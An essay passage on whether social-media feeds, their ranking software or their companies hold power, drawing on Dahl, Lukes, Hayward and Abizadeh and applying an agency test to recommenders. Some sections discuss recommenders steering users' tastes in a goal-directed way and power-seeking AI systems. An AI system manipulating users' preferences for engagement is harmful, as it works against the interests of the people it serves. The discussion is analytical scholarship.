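Facebook presented its 2018 formula as a way to make time on Facebook more valuable, even if people spent less of it there. But the formula replaced one set of recorded responses with another, and political parties soon learned which posts would earn the new ones. A regulator that wants a different objective would therefore have to track what publishers and politicians post in the months after the change, as well as how long people scroll.

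## Whether influence without a holder counts as power

Even if a regulator did all this tracking and could say exactly how Facebook's 2018 formula had changed what Polish parties posted, people could still disagree about whether anyone had exercised power, since nobody at Facebook seems to have wanted more attack posts. Part of that disagreement is about what "power" means. Many theorists regard power as an "essentially contested" concept, one whose proper use people will always dispute, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* notes that others disagree. The definition matters for feeds because it determines whether software without aims could have power.

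### What a holder of power needs

*The Concept of Power*, published by the political scientist Robert Dahl in 1957, gives the best-known definition, which is that one person has power over another to the extent that the first can get the second to act differently. A man on a street corner who commands passing drivers to keep right has no power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who makes them turn at a junction where most would have driven straight on does have power. Skeptics about feeds think that feeds, like the man on the corner, mostly don't change what people do.

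Dahl measured power by subtraction. If a student has a 1% chance of reading a book over the holidays, and a 99% chance when his professor threatens to fail him, the professor's power is 0.98. By the same subtraction, X's ranked feed has a power of about 0.055 over whether people call the investigations of Trump unacceptable, at least among those who had been using the chronological feed.

Dahl's measure of power doesn't depend on intentions, and it can be negative. He imagines a father whose son always goes swimming when asked to mow the lawn. The Chinese platform whose bedtime reminders kept viewers awake is a similar case. Dahl's definition excludes software because the holder must be a person or a human group such as a government. But he admits that everyday speech allows power relations with objects, and his only reason for leaving them out is that human beings will keep him busy enough.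 This narrows his subject but doesn't show that software can't hold power.

In *Power*, the political theorist Peter Morriss treats power as a form of ability, so power in its most general sense is any capacity to bring about effects. He also distinguishes affecting an outcome from effecting (accomplishing) it. If a man takes out his wallet to give money to a beggar and a thief robs him, the man helped cause the robbery but didn't exercise power to bring it about.

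Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, turns this idea into a "welcome test". An agent has exercised power only if it favored the outcome. It has power in advance only if the outcome would happen if the agent favored it. By this test, Facebook had the power to make its feed calmer, as its emergency measures showed. But it didn't exercise power when Polish parties turned to attacks, unless someone at the company welcomed that change.

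Abizadeh's account also allows for power without intervention. *Power and Luck* (2012) discusses the political theorist Brian Barry, who defined power as an ability to change outcomes in the direction one desires. Barry thought that people who get what they want without intervening are only lucky. Abizadeh replies with the example of a mafia godfather whose henchmen guess his wishes and carry them out before he says a word. The godfather is surely more powerful than a boss who has to give orders.

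People also work on behalf of a successful ranking model without an order from it. Engineers maintain it, executives defend it in court, and creators adapt their videos to it. But unlike the godfather, a standard ranker doesn't prefer any outcome, so it fails the welcome test however much people do for it. Abizadeh sets aside the causal powers of objects and the power of social structures as separate subjects. Someone who says that a feed has power in the way that a drug has power to cause sleep is talking about the causal powers of objects.

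The sociologist Steven Lukes is best known for a third "dimension" of power, beyond winning open conflicts and controlling the agenda. Power in this sense shapes people's desires and beliefs in ways that work against their interests, which is close to what Russell fears from feeds. To show that this has happened, a researcher would have to establish what people would otherwise have wanted and that those wants would have served them better. Critics called this idea of people's "real" interests paternalist.

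In *Nobody to Shoot?* (2012), Lukes and the political scientist Clarissa Hayward debate whether power must belong to an agent. Lukes thinks it must, because people look for power partly to know whom to hold responsible. The agent can be a group, and it need not intend the effects or even act, but it must have been able to act otherwise. On this view, Facebook had power over the parties from the day it adopted the formula, before any warning arrived, because it could have adopted a different one.

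Hayward defends what she calls "Power without the Powerful". Her main example is American housing. From the 1930s, the Federal Housing Administration guaranteed home loans for white buyers on condition that they bought in racially exclusive neighborhoods. This gave white homeowners a financial interest in keeping their neighborhoods exclusive, and the interest outlived the policy. Homeowners and officials can now keep poor and Black families out of good housing simply by looking after their own property and budgets. Hayward counts such arrangements as power if they come from human action, limit people unequally and could be changed.

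A ranking formula can have similar lasting effects. Publishers who learned to earn views from outrage have an interest in rankings that reward it, no matter who designed the original formula. Hayward's account allows power without a holder, but it doesn't make the software a holder, because the structures she describes consist of human rules and habits.

| Account | Does the holder need aims? | Who could have power over a feed's users |
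|---|---|---|
| Capacity to bring about effects | No | Anything, including the software |
| Dahl | No, but it must be a person or human group | The company |
| Lukes | It must be able to act otherwise, but need not intend the effect | The company and its managers |
| Abizadeh | Yes, it must be able to favor outcomes | The company, for outcomes that would follow if it favored them |
| Hayward | No holder needed | The whole arrangement |

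### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Two of these accounts require an agent, so it matters whether any part of a feed is one. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental test, based on the idea that agents are systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

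Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Because of ice, it ends up on the side it chooses only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If someone changes the cheese's chance of being on the right to 0.1, the two figures swap. A mouse that has learned about the change will go left, so it passes the test.

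A thermostat fails the test for agency because it would keep turning on the heater in cold weather even if an engineer had rewired the heater to cool the room. But designers who had known about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its designers passes. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction in machine learning, where they count the training process as an agent but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

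To apply this to feeds, suppose that angry posts suddenly start to put people off commenting. A ranking model with frozen weights keeps making predictions by the same rule. Its output may still change, because a model like X's reads each user's recent history, and Ana's will soon contain fewer comments on angry posts. A system that retrains daily, like LinkedIn's, adapts more fully. Within days it predicts fewer comments on angry posts and ranks them lower.

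Suppose instead that people comment on angry posts as much as ever but then delete the app. A standard ranker would still predict the comments correctly, so retraining would not move the angry posts down. The company might move them down because of an A/B test or a worried manager. The retrained system is therefore an agent with respect to comments but not lost users, while the company is an agent with respect to both.

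Some researchers have proposed training a recommender on the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that whether this works depends on how the user model was made. If it was made from past clicks, those clicks already reflect earlier recommendations. If people had reacted differently to those recommendations, the model's predictions would be different, and so would the new recommendations. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as the recommender influencing people "in a goal-directed way".

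If political posts make a user fonder of politics, a ranker that learns only from the next click will show them more politics once it is retrained on their changed clicks. It would do the same if an election had changed their tastes, so calling this steering seems too strong. A better sign of steering is whether the system gives up clicks now because changing the user's tastes would bring more clicks later. Training on the next click normally doesn't reward that.

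Another method in the paper could help interpret X's conservative tilt. It tests whether an agent wants something for its own sake by cutting the link between that thing and everything it leads to, then checking whether the agent still responds. The mouse stops responding to the ice if its own position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. Likewise, if conservative posts stopped bringing in engagement, a company that wanted only engagement would have no reason to keep favoring them, while an owner who wanted to promote conservative opinions would still do so.

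### Where the system ends

The thermostat example shows that the answer depends on what counts as part of the system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that an observer has to choose where an agent's boundary lies, and also what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes count as adaptation. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick, which can count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings. For a frozen ranker, the observer has to choose whether a new list for Ana counts as adaptation when the rule that produced it has not changed.

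*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency depend on the observer's perspective, so it is no longer an objective feature of a system. It proposes looking instead at how systems process information, and reserves agency for the highest of three levels of processing.

The objection has limited force in the case of feeds. Once someone specifies which parts of the system and which effects they mean, experiments can settle the answer, and two people who choose the same boundary should get the same result. Choosing the boundary is easier with a purpose in mind, and Morriss lists three: practical, moral and evaluative. A video maker who has lost her audience wants to know who could restore it, and the company could. Someone assigning blame also needs to find people who could have acted otherwise. But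 judging whether a country's public life leaves its citizens free requires including the politicians and publishers who have adapted to the feed.

Drawing a system's boundary in the wrong place can hide its goal. Kenton and colleagues describe a common design in reinforcement learning, in which one component, the critic, predicts the reward from each action, and another, the actor, picks the action the critic rates highest. The critic is trained only to predict accurately, so an analyst who treats it as the only agent will miss that the system, through the actor's choices, is trying to influence the reward.

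Most rankers have nearly the same structure, with the prediction model as the critic and the sorting rule as the actor. The model therefore only makes predictions, but we can infer little about the ranking policy from this.

### Four questions about lasting power

An agent can have very little power, as the mouse does. Lasting power also depends on what happens to the influence over time.

| Question | Frozen ranking model | Continually retrained system | Company |
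|---|---|---|---|
| Does it keep its influence when opposed? | Only while people leave it running | It adapts to users and creators but has no defense against its operator | Often, by suing, lobbying and bargaining |
| Does its influence help it gain more? | No | Yes, through data | Yes, through data and money |
| Can it turn its influence to new ends? | No | It finds new methods for the same objective | Yes, within limits |
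| Who has the influence after a sale? | Whoever runs the copy | The new owner, if the users stay | The old owner loses control but may keep some income |

Opposition matters because many sociologists follow Max Weber, who defined power as the chance of people to realize their own will "even against the resistance of others" (quoted in Who Rules America's *Studying Power*). Creators who learned the weaknesses of a ranker that is never retrained would gradually defeat it. A retrained ranker can recover because their tricks appear in its data, but neither kind can stop an engineer with the authority to turn it off. People protect a recommender because it earns money, as they would a profitable oil well.

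The software behind a ranked feed doesn't resist when a user unfollows accounts the feed led them to, but companies do resist challenges, as Meta did when it sued California. Companies don't always win. Instagram, for example, reversed some of its changes because of pressure from users.

On the second question, more users give a retrained system better data, but only the company can reinvest the revenue and decide how far the system expands. Even that control does not guarantee success, as Facebook's losses to TikTok showed.

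The company and the software differ most clearly in whether they can use their influence for new ends. Carlsmith roughly defines power as something useful for many kinds of goals, but a retrained ranker can apply what it learns only to the objective it has. Someone has to change the formula before the same predictions can promote an owner's posts or demote miracle cures. The company can do both, though changing a general objective may not produce the result it wanted.

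TikTok's American sale shows that a feed's influence depends on its users as well as its algorithm. The buyers were to license a copy of the algorithm, which would influence nobody without American users. The sale of Twitter is harder to reconcile with the view that the company holds the power, because researchers found a rightward tilt both before and after the sale. This might be an example of Hayward's power without a holder, but the studies measured different things, and the supply of posts could explain much of the tilt.

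### When people supply the awareness

Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that combine capability, planning and strategic awareness, but the software need not have all three itself. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no understanding of nuclear politics. Its makers supplied that understanding and the planning.

A feed and its operator can divide the work in the same way. The software sorts posts for billions of people, managers plan years ahead, and executives and lawyers understand the consequences of losing users or a court case. If "the system" means the software and its operator together, it has planning and strategic awareness, and it can direct far more attention than its staff could by hand.

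This is mostly the old worry about companies with powerful tools, and everyone already knew the awareness lay with the companies. But it matters in practice whether people or software do the planning. Human planners are slow, disagree with each other and write memos, some of which have reached journalists. Software that did its own planning would leave fewer records, and outsiders couldn't stop it by persuading or replacing its managers.

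When a system's awareness comes from people, it is also limited to what those people know. Facebook's managers understood visits and revenue much better than they understood Polish politics, and they learned about the attack posts from the parties. So the software and its operator together can be aware of their market but unaware of some of their effects on users until somebody tells them.

Even then, it can be hard to find anyone who accepts responsibility. Hayward and Lukes end with a scene from John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*, in which a tenant farmer wants to shoot whoever is destroying his home. The tractor driver blames the bank, and says the bank takes orders from the East to make the land profitable. A creator who asks why her audience vanished might similarly hear that the engineer followed a test, the manager had a growth target, and the chief executive was worried about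 competition from TikTok.

Lukes warns that powerful people benefit from this kind of answer. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, senior Pentagon officials said the Constitution had limited what they could do, while a Michigan sheriff ignored his governor's plea to wait for formal requests and sent help. How constrained someone really was is a matter of judgment. Hayward accepts the warning but thinks blame isn't the only kind of responsibility. People who together keep a harmful arrangement going can share a duty to change it even if none of them did anything wrong.

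### Blind, delegated or joint

*Blind influence* is the easiest description to defend, since it requires only an effect that nobody foresaw and no part of the software represented. The extra viewing caused by the bedtime reminders qualifies. Whether it counts as power depends on the definition. Under Dahl's measure, the platform would have negative power over its viewers' bedtimes. Abizadeh would say the platform had merely caused the viewing, unless it had favored that outcome.

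*Blind accumulation* is harder to defend. Feeds have accumulated attention, but companies wanted attention, even if no engineer planned the total effect of thousands of small gains. Unintended effects on tastes and politics may not build up in the same way. The X experiment suggests that a ranked feed's effect on opinions may level off within a couple of months, though creators who keep adapting to a ranking could still make its influence grow.

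*Delegated power* fits cases in which an owner chose a direction, understood roughly what would happen and could reverse the decision, as with Facebook's emergency measures and YouTube's demotion of borderline videos. The term fits less well the longer the software is trained, because the owner knows less about why it ranks one post above another.

*Joint power* best describes ordinary engagement ranking. The company chooses the objective, and the software makes billions of selections that nobody at the company could make or predict. Neither would have much influence alone. Printers and their presses also depend on each other, but ranking software differs from a press because it selects different content for each reader.

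Creators, politicians and users can also share in joint power, and the more their choices contribute to an effect, the closer the case comes to what Hayward describes. One way to judge how close is to ask whether the company could undo the effect by itself. X could have removed Musk's multiplier in an afternoon. Facebook could have restored its old formula almost as quickly, but the Polish parties would still have known that attacks spread, and each would have had to trust its rivals to stop attacking.
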